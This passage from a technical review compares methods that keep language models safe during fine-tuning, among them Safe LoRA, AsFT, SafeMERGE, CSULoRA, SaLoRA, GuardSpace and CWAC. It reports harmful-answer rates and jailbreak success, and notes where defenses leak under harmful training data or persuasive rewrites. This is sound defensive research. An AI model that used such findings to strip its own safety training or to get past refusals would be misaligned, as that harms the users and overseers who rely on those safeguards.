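The large asymmetry doesn't show that leaving V itself makes a model unsafe. The second axis comes from training a model to be harmful, so short moves along it ought to be dangerous. Nearly every other direction in weight space is also almost perpendicular to V, and many seem fairly harmless. When Yang and colleagues plotted two random axes for Llama-2, they found a region around the starting point where the model stayed safe.

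The measure also records the longest tolerated step in either direction along an axis. A model that tolerated moves away from the base model but not back towards it would get the same score as one that tolerated both equally. So the table doesn't resolve the worry about sign, which applies to every method that confines updates to V.

As a second piece of evidence, Yang and colleagues report that harmful updates are closer to perpendicular to V than random directions are, with an average cosine of 0.0006 compared with 0.0085. The random figure is puzzling because it is over forty times the expected value. Llama-2-7B's smallest weight matrices have 16.8 million entries, and two independent random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. Compared with that value, the harmful updates are no closer to perpendicular than chance.

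### AsFT's results

The default test used 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. A classifier judged whether the answers to new harmful prompts were unsafe. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers, both in percent.

| Task and model | LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, Llama-2-7B | 84.3 / 17.6 | 81.2 / 5.6 | 84.3 / 4.0 |
| News topics, Llama-3-8B | 90.3 / 73.6 | 87.8 / 26.4 | 92.3 / 15.2 |
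| News topics, Qwen-2-7B | 90.3 / 49.2 | 85.5 / 8.4 | 87.9 / 5.2 |
| News topics, Gemma-2-9B | 88.3 / 32.0 | 84.7 / 8.4 | 86.6 / 6.0 |
| Film reviews, Llama-2-7B | 94.5 / 48.0 | 89.2 / 11.2 | 93.3 / 6.0 |
| Mathematics, Llama-2-7B | 23.8 / 56.0 | 23.6 / 36.0 | 26.0 / 14.4 |

AsFT was safer and more accurate than Safe LoRA in every row. The comparison is reasonably fair, because Yang and colleagues tried several settings for Safe LoRA and chose the one with the best trade-off, which corrected 40 layers. But Safe LoRA did slightly better on safety when 5% of the news data was harmful (1.6% harmful answers, against 2.0% for AsFT) and when 15% was (4.2% against 6.8%). At 20%, Safe LoRA left 20.0% harmful answers and AsFT left 6.0%.

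Raising λ improved safety but eventually lowered accuracy. On the news task, harmful answers fell from 17.6% with no penalty to 4.0% at λ = 1 and 0.8% at λ = 100. Accuracy held at 84.3% at λ = 1 but dropped to 74.5% at λ = 100. A plain penalty on size would probably produce a similar curve.

The mathematics results are less reliable. In the main comparison, AsFT raises accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%, but in the λ experiment it lowers accuracy from 26.0% to 23.8% at the same λ. The two numbers may have been swapped in one of the tables. The harmful share at λ = 1 also differs, at 14.4% in one table and 3.2% in the other.

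AsFT also works with full fine-tuning, where it added 7.5% to training time and 8.3% to memory use. Across four shares of harmful news data, models trained with AsFT averaged 5.0% harmful answers and 88.3% accuracy. Safe LoRA averaged 12.6% and 72.2%, so its correction reduced accuracy much more with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

Like Safe LoRA, AsFT needs both the base and the aligned checkpoint. For developers who lack the base model, Yang and colleagues also tried a version that finds a harmful direction by training on harmful data, then steers fine-tuning away from it. Averaged over five dataset sizes, this version cut harmful answers from 14.8% to 9.0%, while ordinary AsFT cut them to 3.2%. If AsFT is mostly a penalty on size, though, a developer without the base model could drop C from the loss and might lose little.

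### SafeMERGE: blending in a safer update

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, leave training alone and reuse Safe LoRA's test to decide which layers to change. In each layer whose cosine falls below the threshold, they blend the update with one from a second, safety-tuned model:

ΔW_merged = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

With α = 0.7, the value used in one experiment on Qwen-2, a layer that fails the test keeps 70% of its own update and adds 30% of the safe one. Layers that pass keep their update unchanged.

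To make ΔW_safe, Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on harmful prompts paired with safe responses from a public dataset. They trained separate models on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and kept the least harmful one. A developer needs to do this only once per aligned model, because the same safe update works for any later task. The merging can run on a CPU.

At best, Safe LoRA normally brings a layer back to the aligned model's behavior, whereas SafeMERGE's blending adds new safety training. The table covers models fine-tuned on school mathematics with no harmful examples. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe when the model was given a set of harmful prompts.

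| Model | Untuned | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

SafeMERGE produced fewer harmful answers than Safe LoRA on all four models and left three of them safer than they were before fine-tuning. Results for the same models were similar on biomedical questions, where Llama-2's share of harmful answers fell from 12.5% to 10.7% with Safe LoRA and to 8.1% with SafeMERGE, at nearly the same accuracy.

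Much of SafeMERGE's advantage over Safe LoRA probably comes from the safety examples. Djuhera and colleagues also tested SafeInstruct, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data and does not use V. It left fewer harmful answers than Safe LoRA in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. SafeMERGE did better than SafeInstruct in seven and tied in the eighth, so blending after fine-tuning seems to be a better use of safety data than mixing it in.

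The role of V is harder to determine. Choosing the layers by Euclidean distance instead of the cosine gave much worse results. On Llama-3.1, accuracy fell to 42.1% and the harmful share was 17.4%. This suggests that the choice of layers matters, but the accuracy is strangely low. It is more than 30 points below the untuned model's, while another baseline, which merged all the weights with the aligned model's, had an accuracy of 77.1%. Comparing the method with one that merges the same number of randomly chosen layers would better isolate V's contribution.

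Djuhera and colleagues take a low cosine to mean that an update is perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction. But the test ignores sign, so it can't detect opposition. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, and the method merged 28 to 34 layers per model.

SafeMERGE therefore needs more reference material than Safe LoRA or AsFT. It uses the base and aligned checkpoints for the test, and a safety dataset and a second fine-tuning run for the blend.

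### CSULoRA: four blocks and a sliding penalty

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) corrects every layer after training, but by different amounts in different directions. It takes the singular value decomposition of V and keeps enough of the largest components to account for 95% of V's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). The output directions of those components give a left projector P_L, and the input directions give a right projector P_R. Dropping the smallest components avoids the problem with Safe LoRA's exact formula.

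Applying the projectors on both sides splits the update into four blocks, according to whether its inputs and its outputs lie inside V's main subspaces. CSULoRA keeps the block that is inside on both sides and looks for the smallest change that reduces the other three. For each of these blocks it minimizes

½‖X − ΔW_b‖² + ½λ_b‖X‖²

where ΔW_b is the original block and X its replacement. Setting the derivative to zero gives X = ΔW_b/(1 + λ_b), so no search or training is necessary. The penalty λ_b comes from the block energies E:

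λ_b = E_b / (E_inside + 0.05·E_total)

The small extra term keeps the denominator above zero when the update has almost nothing inside both subspaces.

The two-dimensional example from earlier shows the calculation using only V's first piece, which has output direction (0.6, 0.8) and input direction (1, 0). The update has rows (2, −2) and (1, −1) and a total energy of 10.

| Output | Input | Block, row by row | Energy | Multiplier |
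|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Inside | (1.2, 0), (1.6, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Inside | Outside | (0, −1.2), (0, −1.6) | 4 | 0.53 |
| Outside | Inside | (0.8, 0), (−0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.82 |
| Outside | Outside | (0, −0.8), (0, 0.6) | 1 | 0.82 |

For the block whose outputs are inside and whose inputs are outside, the denominator is 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.5, so the penalty is 4/4.5 = 0.89 and the multiplier is 1/1.89 = 0.53. The block shrinks to rows (0, −0.64) and (0, −0.85). Adding all four blocks gives a corrected update with rows (1.85, −1.29) and (1.11, −0.36), which has 65% of the original energy. The corrected update has rank two, but the original had rank one, so CSULoRA ends by finding the closest matrix of the original rank, which here removes another 1.4% of the energy.

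Oddly, the block entirely outside V loses 18% of its length in this example, while the one half inside V loses 47%, only because it is larger. The rule penalizes a block for its energy, regardless of whether the block lies partly or wholly outside V.

CSULoRA's correction can also be strong. If an update lies wholly outside the safety subspace on both sides, the penalty is 1/0.05 = 20 and the multiplier is 1/21, so CSULoRA removes about 95% of the update's length. How strongly it corrects a real layer depends on how many directions make up 95% of V's energy, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues do not report.

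The tests used two small models, 19,000 examples of instructions with several constraints, and 1,000 harmful examples. Utility is the average score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows such constraints. Attack success is the share of AdvBench prompts whose answers contain no recognized refusal phrase.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B utility | Llama-3.2-3B attack success | Gemma-3-4B utility | Gemma-3-4B attack success |
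|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

On Gemma, CSULoRA is only a little better than Safe LoRA. On Llama, Safe LoRA failed completely, and the threshold may be the reason. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the released code's default threshold of 0.5 and also tried 0.35, which corrected very few layers. With the same cosine test, Djuhera and colleagues got their best results at 0.65 or above. A higher threshold might have narrowed the gap on Llama considerably.

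CSULoRA kept about 60% of the utility that Llama had gained from fine-tuning. The four blocks may separate useful changes from harmful ones, or the smaller update may just weaken both. The paper has no scale-matched control, which would help distinguish these explanations, and each result comes from a single random seed. A practical advantage of the method is that it needs only the two checkpoints, and the developer doesn't have to choose a threshold or a number of layers.

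### Pruning whole layers, or adding safety back

SPLoRA, introduced in *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), deletes the updates that Safe LoRA would replace. It measures the distance between each update and its projection, then removes the updates with the largest distances. Its metric rescales the distances by statistics shared across layers, so it ranks the layers exactly as plain Euclidean distance would. On dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, Llama-2's attack success rate was 25.3% after LoRA, 8.6% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with SPLoRA, and SPLoRA's summaries were slightly better than Safe LoRA's. Deletion worked at least as well as projection in this test, which fits the suspicion that Safe LoRA works mainly by erasing updates. In the CSULoRA tests, however, SPLoRA left attack success above 50% on both models.

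*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the fine-tuning update in place and adds a correction to it. The method needs no base model, because the researchers make an unsafe counterpart by training the aligned model on 500 harmful answers. They subtract the counterpart's weights from the aligned model's to get a safety vector. They then run 128 harmful prompts with refusals through the aligned model, find the main directions in its layers' outputs, and add to the fine-tuned model only the part of the safety vector that lies along those directions. On a question-classification task, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on AdvBench from 4% to 100% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 64% against 63%. Adding a whole safety vector, as the earlier method RESTA does, cut accuracy to 25%. The paper's main comparisons do not include Safe LoRA.

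Zhou and colleagues claim that this subspace stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from the model's general abilities. Their main evidence is from training Llama-3.1-8B to resist jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing. This training raised refusals on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but cut the IFEval score from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the projected part of the change to the original model gave the same 98% refusal rate and an IFEval score of 81.9. The projection clearly removed something damaging, but this doesn't show that the remaining directions serve only safety, and more direct tests by Ponkshe and colleagues are evidence against this separation.

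## SaLoRA and GuardSpace: protecting the aligned model's responses to harmful prompts

SaLoRA and GuardSpace record how each layer of the aligned model processes a few hundred harmful prompts that the model refuses, then restrict fine-tuning so that this processing changes little or not at all. Unlike Safe LoRA and most of its successors, they do not use the base model.

### The null-space condition

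Run the harmful prompts through the aligned model and collect the vectors that enter one layer, one for each token. Side by side as columns, they form a matrix X. The layer's outputs on these tokens are W₀X before fine-tuning and (W₀ + ΔW)X afterwards, so they stay the same exactly when

ΔW·X = 0

Every row of ΔW must then be perpendicular to every column of X. Ordinary training won't produce such an update, but multiplying any update on the right by the right projector P will. P must remove the part of each row that lies in the span of X's columns and keep the rest.

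Finding P directly from X is awkward because a few hundred prompts contain thousands of tokens. The product XXᵀ is easier to handle because its size depends only on the layer's input width, and a program can build it up one token at a time. For the attention matrices of Llama-2-7B, XXᵀ is 4,096 by 4,096.

Replacing X with XXᵀ is safe because XXᵀ sends to zero exactly the directions that the harmful tokens never use. If vᵀX = 0, then vᵀXXᵀ = 0. Conversely, if vᵀXXᵀ = 0, multiplying on the right by v gives ‖Xᵀv‖² = 0, so vᵀX = 0.

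Since XXᵀ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, its singular value decomposition has the form QΛQᵀ. The columns of Q are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue in Λ is the total squared size of the harmful tokens along one of them. Collecting the directions with eigenvalue zero in a matrix Q̂ gives the projector:

P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ, so PX = 0 and (W₀ + ΔW·P)X = W₀X

Suppose a layer receives two tokens from harmful prompts as the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8). Then XXᵀ has rows (45, 60) and (60, 80). Its eigenvalues are 125, along (0.6, 0.8), and 0, along (0.8, −0.6). P projects onto the second direction, so its rows are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). The update from the earlier examples, with rows (2, −2) and (1, −1), shifts the output for (3, 4) by (−2, −1). Multiplying the update on the right by P gives rows (2.24, −1.68) and (1.12, −0.84), which reduces the shift to zero. The projected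 update keeps 98% of its squared size, so the protection here can't come from shrinking the update.

Adding a third harmful token, (0.4, −0.3), changes the eigenvalues to 125 and 0.25. Neither is zero, so the exact projector is the zero matrix and the layer can't learn anything. Treating 0.25 as zero restores the previous P, but the projected update then shifts the output for the new token by (1.4, 0.7). The same choice arises in real layers, because several hundred prompts can easily contain more tokens than the layer has input dimensions (4,096).

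### SaLoRA: a fixed filter on the outputs

Li and colleagues first trained linear classifiers on Llama-2-chat-7B's activations to recognize harmful prompts paired with safe responses, then applied the classifiers to fine-tuned versions of the model. Accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer. Cao and colleagues later found no such loss at the last token of the request, but Li and colleagues had averaged over all the tokens, including those of the response.

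To protect these activations, they take 70% of the prompts in AdvBench, with safe responses, and compute the layer's outputs W₀X. The 32 strongest output directions form the columns of a matrix U. SaLoRA then places a fixed "safety module" after the LoRA matrices:

ΔW = C·BA, with C = I − UUᵀ

This is a weaker restriction than ΔW·X = 0. Because the module multiplies the update on the left, the output for a harmful prompt can still change, but only in directions perpendicular to those 32. If W₀ in the two-dimensional example is the identity, C equals P but is on the other side of the update. The output for (3, 4) then changes by (−0.8, 0.6), compared with (−2, −1) without protection and zero with the null-space projector.

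The module also makes training harder, so Li and colleagues choose special starting values for B and A. They take the components of W₀'s singular value decomposition with the largest singular values and keep only the part whose outputs lie in the 32 main directions that the new task uses. They subtract C·BA from the frozen weights, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training starts. Without this initialization, SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA on commonsense questions. The preparation took 0.12 hours, compared with about three hours for training. The saved adapter is twice the usual size.

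The main test was one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca with a LoRA rank of 16. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe on the 30% of AdvBench that Li and colleagues held out.

| Model | Untuned | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
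| Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

The Mistral result is surprising because a method that only preserved the untuned model's responses should have left about 48% of answers unsafe, so SaLoRA does more than preserve them. Li and colleagues guess that fine-tuning weakened other features, which made the safety features relatively stronger.

On eight commonsense tasks, SaLoRA's average accuracy at rank 16 was 62.9%, against 59.2% for LoRA, and unsafe answers fell from 7.8% to zero. More than half of the accuracy gain came from one task, HellaSwag. At rank 32, all of the gain came from HellaSwag, and LoRA's average on the other seven tasks was slightly higher than SaLoRA's.

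### The 2026 survey's test of SaLoRA

In a survey of fine-tuning security, Wenjuan Li and colleagues (a different group) tested SaLoRA on two smaller models, first with 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples and then with 5,000 examples that included 250 harmful question-answer pairs. They measured refusals on 100 harmful requests.

| Model and data | Untuned | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmless | 82% | 95% | 99% |
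| Qwen3-4B, harmless | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 5% harmful | 82% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B, 5% harmful | 100% | 6% | 12% |

On Llama, ordinary LoRA raised refusals from 82% to 95%, while SaLoRA raised them to 99%. Ordinary LoRA therefore caused no safety loss for SaLoRA to prevent, and SaLoRA led to only four more refusals than LoRA out of 100 requests.

With 5% harmful data, SaLoRA reduced attack success only from 96% to 84% on Llama and from 94% to 88% on Qwen. The survey recommends SaLoRA for avoiding accidental damage during harmless fine-tuning, which seems reasonable, though the survey's own harmless runs are too mild to support the recommendation. SaLoRA may fail on harmful data because training on harmful answers directly pushes the model to change its responses to harmful prompts, and SaLoRA leaves more than 99% of the output directions open to that change.

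### GuardSpace: the null-space projector inside the network

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce SaLoRA. It did worse than every other baseline in their setup, so they left it out of their comparison. Their own method, GuardSpace, imposes ΔW·X = 0 itself, after choosing which part of the weights to train.

To make that choice, GuardSpace multiplies W₀ by XXᵀ, which magnifies the layer's action on the directions that harmful prompts use most. It decomposes the product into pieces ordered by strength, then multiplies each piece by the inverse of XXᵀ so that the pieces add up to W₀. The strong pieces should matter most for the response to harmful prompts, so GuardSpace freezes them and uses the 128 weakest as the starting values of B and A. If XXᵀ has no inverse, GuardSpace adds a positive amount to its diagonal until it does.

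Freezing the strong pieces probably does not protect much by itself. Ordinary LoRA freezes all of W₀, and fine-tuning still weakens refusals, because the trainable matrices feed into the same output and can cancel what the frozen weights contribute.

The second part of GuardSpace builds P from the harmful prompts and places it permanently in front of the trainable matrices, so the layer computes (W′ + BAP)x, where W′ is W₀ minus the starting value of BAP. For any input in the sample, BAP gives zero however training changes B and A. This holds for any optimizer, because P is part of the network and acts on every input.

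Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 1,000 school mathematics examples of which a tenth were harmful:

| Starting values | Projector | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (ordinary LoRA) | No | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Weakest pieces of W₀ | No | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Zero | Yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Weakest pieces of W₀ | Yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides nearly all of GuardSpace's safety. The starting values mostly affect accuracy, but the accuracy comparison with ordinary LoRA is uneven because the LoRA baseline has rank 8 and GuardSpace trains 128 components.

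GuardSpace continued to limit harmful answers as the harmful share of the fine-tuning data rose. When 20% of the examples were harmful, 2.4% of GuardSpace's answers were harmful, compared with 20.8% for AsFT and 60.0% for LoRA. On the other two models, trained on mathematics with 10% harmful data, GuardSpace's rates were 3.2% (Qwen-2) and 2.8% (Gemma-2). Gemma-2 is a poor test of usefulness, though, because its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 70.2% during fine-tuning.

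The figures for LoRA, Safe LoRA and AsFT on Llama-2 exactly match those in the AsFT paper, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them. Copying them is reasonable because both papers use the same data recipe, but any unreported difference in setup could then skew the comparison for or against GuardSpace.

### Prompts outside the sample

The condition covers only the inputs in X. A new harmful prompt will produce inputs that lie partly outside the sampled directions, and the update can still act on that part. GuardSpace's results are encouraging, since the test prompts were new to the model, but they depended heavily on the sample size. With 120 sampled prompts, 24.8% of answers were harmful. Above roughly 220, the rate settled at 4–6%.

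The source of the prompts mattered less. Prompts from AdvBench, OR-Bench, a third collection and an equal mixture of all three each led to fewer harmful answers than AsFT. Zhang and colleagues call the third collection, their default, RealToxicityPrompts, but their citation and download link are for SORRY-Bench. This matters for anyone repeating the work, because SORRY-Bench consists of harmful requests, while RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentence openings for a model to continue.

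An exact projector also may not protect the whole response to a prompt if X holds only the prompt's tokens. It preserves how the model processes the prompt and which word it chooses first, but each word the model then writes creates new inputs, which X may not contain. SaLoRA's sample includes safe responses as well as prompts, which should help.

### Shifting inputs and the 2026 activation constraint

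X is a record of the aligned model's activations before fine-tuning. If training changes an early layer's outputs, later layers receive different inputs, and a projector built from the old ones may no longer protect them. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, write the change in a layer's output on a harmful prompt, leaving out the nonlinearity and a second-order term, as

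W₀·Δh + ΔW·h

where h is the original input and Δh its shift. A null-space constraint removes only the second term. They conclude that constraining weights alone can't be sufficient.

That conclusion is too general. For a fixed prompt, Δh can only come from changes in earlier layers' outputs, and there are none if every trained layer satisfies ΔW·X = 0 exactly. Shifts have to come from somewhere specific: unsampled prompts, eigenvalues that the method rounded down to zero, or trained layers with no projector. (A developer who fine-tunes repeatedly can also recompute the subspace between tasks, as SafeAnchor does.)

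Shifts are certain to occur in Peng and colleagues' own method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC). They train all the weights but constrain only one matrix per block, the one that writes the feed-forward network's result back into the main stream, and only in intermediate layers. They also round down all eigenvalues below a threshold. After their algorithm projects each gradient, AdamW rescales it entry by entry, which can turn it back towards protected directions and cause further shifts.

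CWAC therefore adds a penalty on the activations. Peng and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They train it on a mix of 30% web pages and 70% harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. Before fine-tuning, they select the 100 features most closely tied to safety and record their values on harmful prompts. At each fine-tuning step, they run a batch of harmful prompts through the current model and penalize the squared distance between its values for these features and the recorded ones. The autoencoder takes 6.5 hours to train, but developers can reuse it when they fine-tune the same model again.

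The paper fine-tuned four models on 5,000 harmless examples from each of three tasks: film reviews, news topics and mathematics. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over the three tasks. These averages are calculated from the individual task results because two of the averages printed in the paper do not match them.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Projection only | Activation penalty only | Both |
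|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

The combination helped clearly on Llama-3 and Gemma and slightly on Llama-2. On Mistral it did worse than projection alone, so the two constraints are not always complementary. The combination had better task accuracy than projection alone on all four models. This is surprising because it adds a restriction, and Peng and colleagues don't propose a mechanism.

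In the main comparison, ordinary fine-tuning gives Llama-2-7B an accuracy of 70.8% on school mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the 23.8% that Zhang and colleagues got with LoRA. CWAC's rate of harmful answers rose from 35% to 68% as the learning rate increased, still below ordinary fine-tuning's 80%. An exact constraint on every layer would hold at any learning rate, at least for the sampled prompts, so the leaks seem to matter in practice. Peng and colleagues did not compare CWAC with SaLoRA or GuardSpace.

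### Freezing single entries instead of whole directions

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, October 2026) introduces WSR-Tune, which starts from the same matrix XXᵀ but comes without the guarantee. It computes XXᵀ from activations on harmful prompts with refusals and uses the eigenvectors Q as new coordinates for the weights, W₀Q. Each column of W₀Q describes how the layer responds to one eigenvector. The null-space condition would freeze every column whose eigenvalue is not zero. WSR-Tune freezes only the 10% of entries in W₀Q for which a small change would most affect the model's loss on refusals, and trains the rest.

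The rule is softer because harmful and harmless prompts use many of the same directions. On data not used to build the coordinates, the frozen entries covered 53% of the squared size of the activations on safety examples and 36% on mathematics problems. Choosing entries by the same rule in the original coordinates gave 32% and 29%. The new coordinates separate the two kinds of input better, but a projector strict enough to erase everything harmful prompts use would also erase much of what mathematics problems use.

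With full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, WSR-Tune lowered attack success from 20.8% to 6.9%, averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of automatically written jailbreak. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 39.0%. Freezing 10% of the entries in the original coordinates lowered attack success to 9.2%, with 40.4% accuracy, so most of the benefit came from choosing entries by importance. The remaining 2.3-point gap may be partly noise, because Kim and colleagues used one random seed, and varying the frozen share between 1% and 50% moved attack success between 5.1% and 8.1% with no steady trend.

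They also built a LoRA version, WSR-LoRA, and compared it with Safe LoRA and SaLoRA. The training data contained no harmful examples. Each cell gives task accuracy, then attack success, both in percent.

| Task and model | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | WSR-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama-2-7B | 36.2 / 25.9 | 31.1 / 8.3 | 38.7 / 30.8 | 33.5 / 7.4 |
| School mathematics, Llama-2-13B | 48.6 / 21.6 | 42.3 / 3.6 | 38.4 / 17.8 | 44.8 / 3.0 |
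| School mathematics, Gemma-2-9B | 70.7 / 12.9 | 69.3 / 4.9 | 68.2 / 11.3 | 70.8 / 5.2 |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 / 5.8 | 22.0 / 3.9 | 23.2 / 6.6 | 24.0 / 4.2 |
| Medical questions, Llama-2-7B | 46.0 / 16.1 | 46.0 / 14.8 | 42.1 / 25.0 | 45.2 / 10.0 |

SaLoRA was less safe than ordinary LoRA in nine of the eleven settings that Kim and colleagues report. WSR-LoRA and Safe LoRA were about equally safe, with WSR-LoRA safer in six settings, but WSR-LoRA usually kept more accuracy.

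The SaLoRA results appear to contradict the original paper mainly because of the jailbreaks used. On plain AdvBench requests, which resemble those in Li and colleagues' main test, Llama-2-7B complied with none after either LoRA or SaLoRA training on school mathematics. On requests that another model had rewritten as persuasive appeals, attacks succeeded 63.4% of the time with LoRA and 70.9% with SaLoRA. Li and colleagues tested one jailbreak, a string of optimized characters appended to the request, and found SaLoRA about as safe as the untuned Llama-3.1-8B. Such a string leaves the original request intact, whereas a persuasive rewrite changes its wording and so probably moves the activations further from the sample.

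A strict null-space projector might do better or worse on rewritten requests. Kim and colleagues cite GuardSpace but did not compare against it, and Zhang and colleagues report no jailbreak tests.

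## Two tests of whether the subspace is specific to safety

Projection shrinks the update, so it can make a fine-tuned model safer even if the subspace has no special connection to safety. Two studies controlled for this. Ponkshe and colleagues compared V's strongest directions with random ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared projection with shrinking the update by the same amount.

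### Keeping the part of an update inside the subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they took the k strongest output directions of V and built the projector P_k, as in the two-dimensional example. They then fully fine-tuned each aligned model twice, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. Finally, they replaced each update ΔW with P_kΔW.

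Their first measurement was the retained energy, the share of the update's squared size that lies inside the subspace:

E_k = ‖P_kΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

In the earlier example this fraction was 8/10. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace of an M-dimensional output space retains k/M, so a random line in the plane retains half. The study used two random controls. One used k of V's singular directions, chosen at random, and the other used directions from a matrix of random numbers.

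For both the mathematics updates and the harmful updates, retained energy grew linearly with k and was about the same for V's strongest directions as for the two controls. So neither kind of training puts an unusual share of its update into the directions that alignment changed most.

The projected models did behave differently, though. The table shows results for projections that kept either the strongest quarter of V's directions or a random quarter. Accuracy is measured on school mathematics, using models trained on mathematics. Harmfulness is the average score, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to AdvBench answers from models trained on harmful data.

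| Model | Accuracy, before → after fine-tuning | Strongest quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, before → after fine-tuning | Strongest quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
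| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In all five models, a harmful update raised harmfulness more when confined to V's strongest directions than when confined to random ones. On Llama-2-7B, the update confined to the strongest directions preserved 36% of the original rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for the one confined to a random quarter of the directions. These results cast doubt on the assumption behind Safe LoRA and its successors, which confine updates to V on the grounds that movement there is safe.

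The strongest directions also preserved more of the mathematics in four of the five models. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to change along V's top directions, whatever the change is for. They describe the effect on useful and harmful learning as equal, but this is only roughly right, because on each of the three larger models accuracy differs by only one percentage point, and on one of them the difference is reversed, while the differences in harmfulness are clearer.

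Keeping 99% of V's directions lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 81% to 77% and its harmfulness from 2.12 to 1.84, although it should have changed almost nothing. This is probably because some of the model's feed-forward matrices have 18,944 outputs but only 3,584 inputs. V has at most 3,584 output directions in those matrices, so its subspace can cover at most 19% of the output space. The random controls have the same limit, so comparing them with V is still fair.

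### Removing that part instead

The second experiment tested the opposite strategy of keeping the update out of the subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then replaced the update with (I − P_k)ΔW. If the harmful part of the update was concentrated in V's top directions, removing them should have lowered harmfulness faster than accuracy.

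Instead, accuracy and harmfulness both fell as the projection removed more directions. Removing V's strongest directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones and lowered harmfulness at about the same rate, so V was a slightly worse choice than random directions.

The plots support this finding better than the tables do. The captions of the mixed-data tables describe keeping the inside part, and the scores rise as k grows, which is consistent with a projection that keeps directions rather than removing them. Under that reading, V still has no consistent advantage. On Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 20% with the strongest quarter and 16% with the random quarter, and harmfulness was 2.90 for both. On Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy was 75% for both, but harmfulness was 1.55 with the strongest quarter and 1.41 with the random one.

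Ponkshe and colleagues also checked whether projection was simply making the models less capable or more likely to refuse requests. On two Qwen models, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within about a point, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests at every setting. They repeated the projections on each of ten individual layers of the smallest Qwen model and found none where projection separated harmful from useful learning.

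### Overlap between useful, harmful and alignment updates

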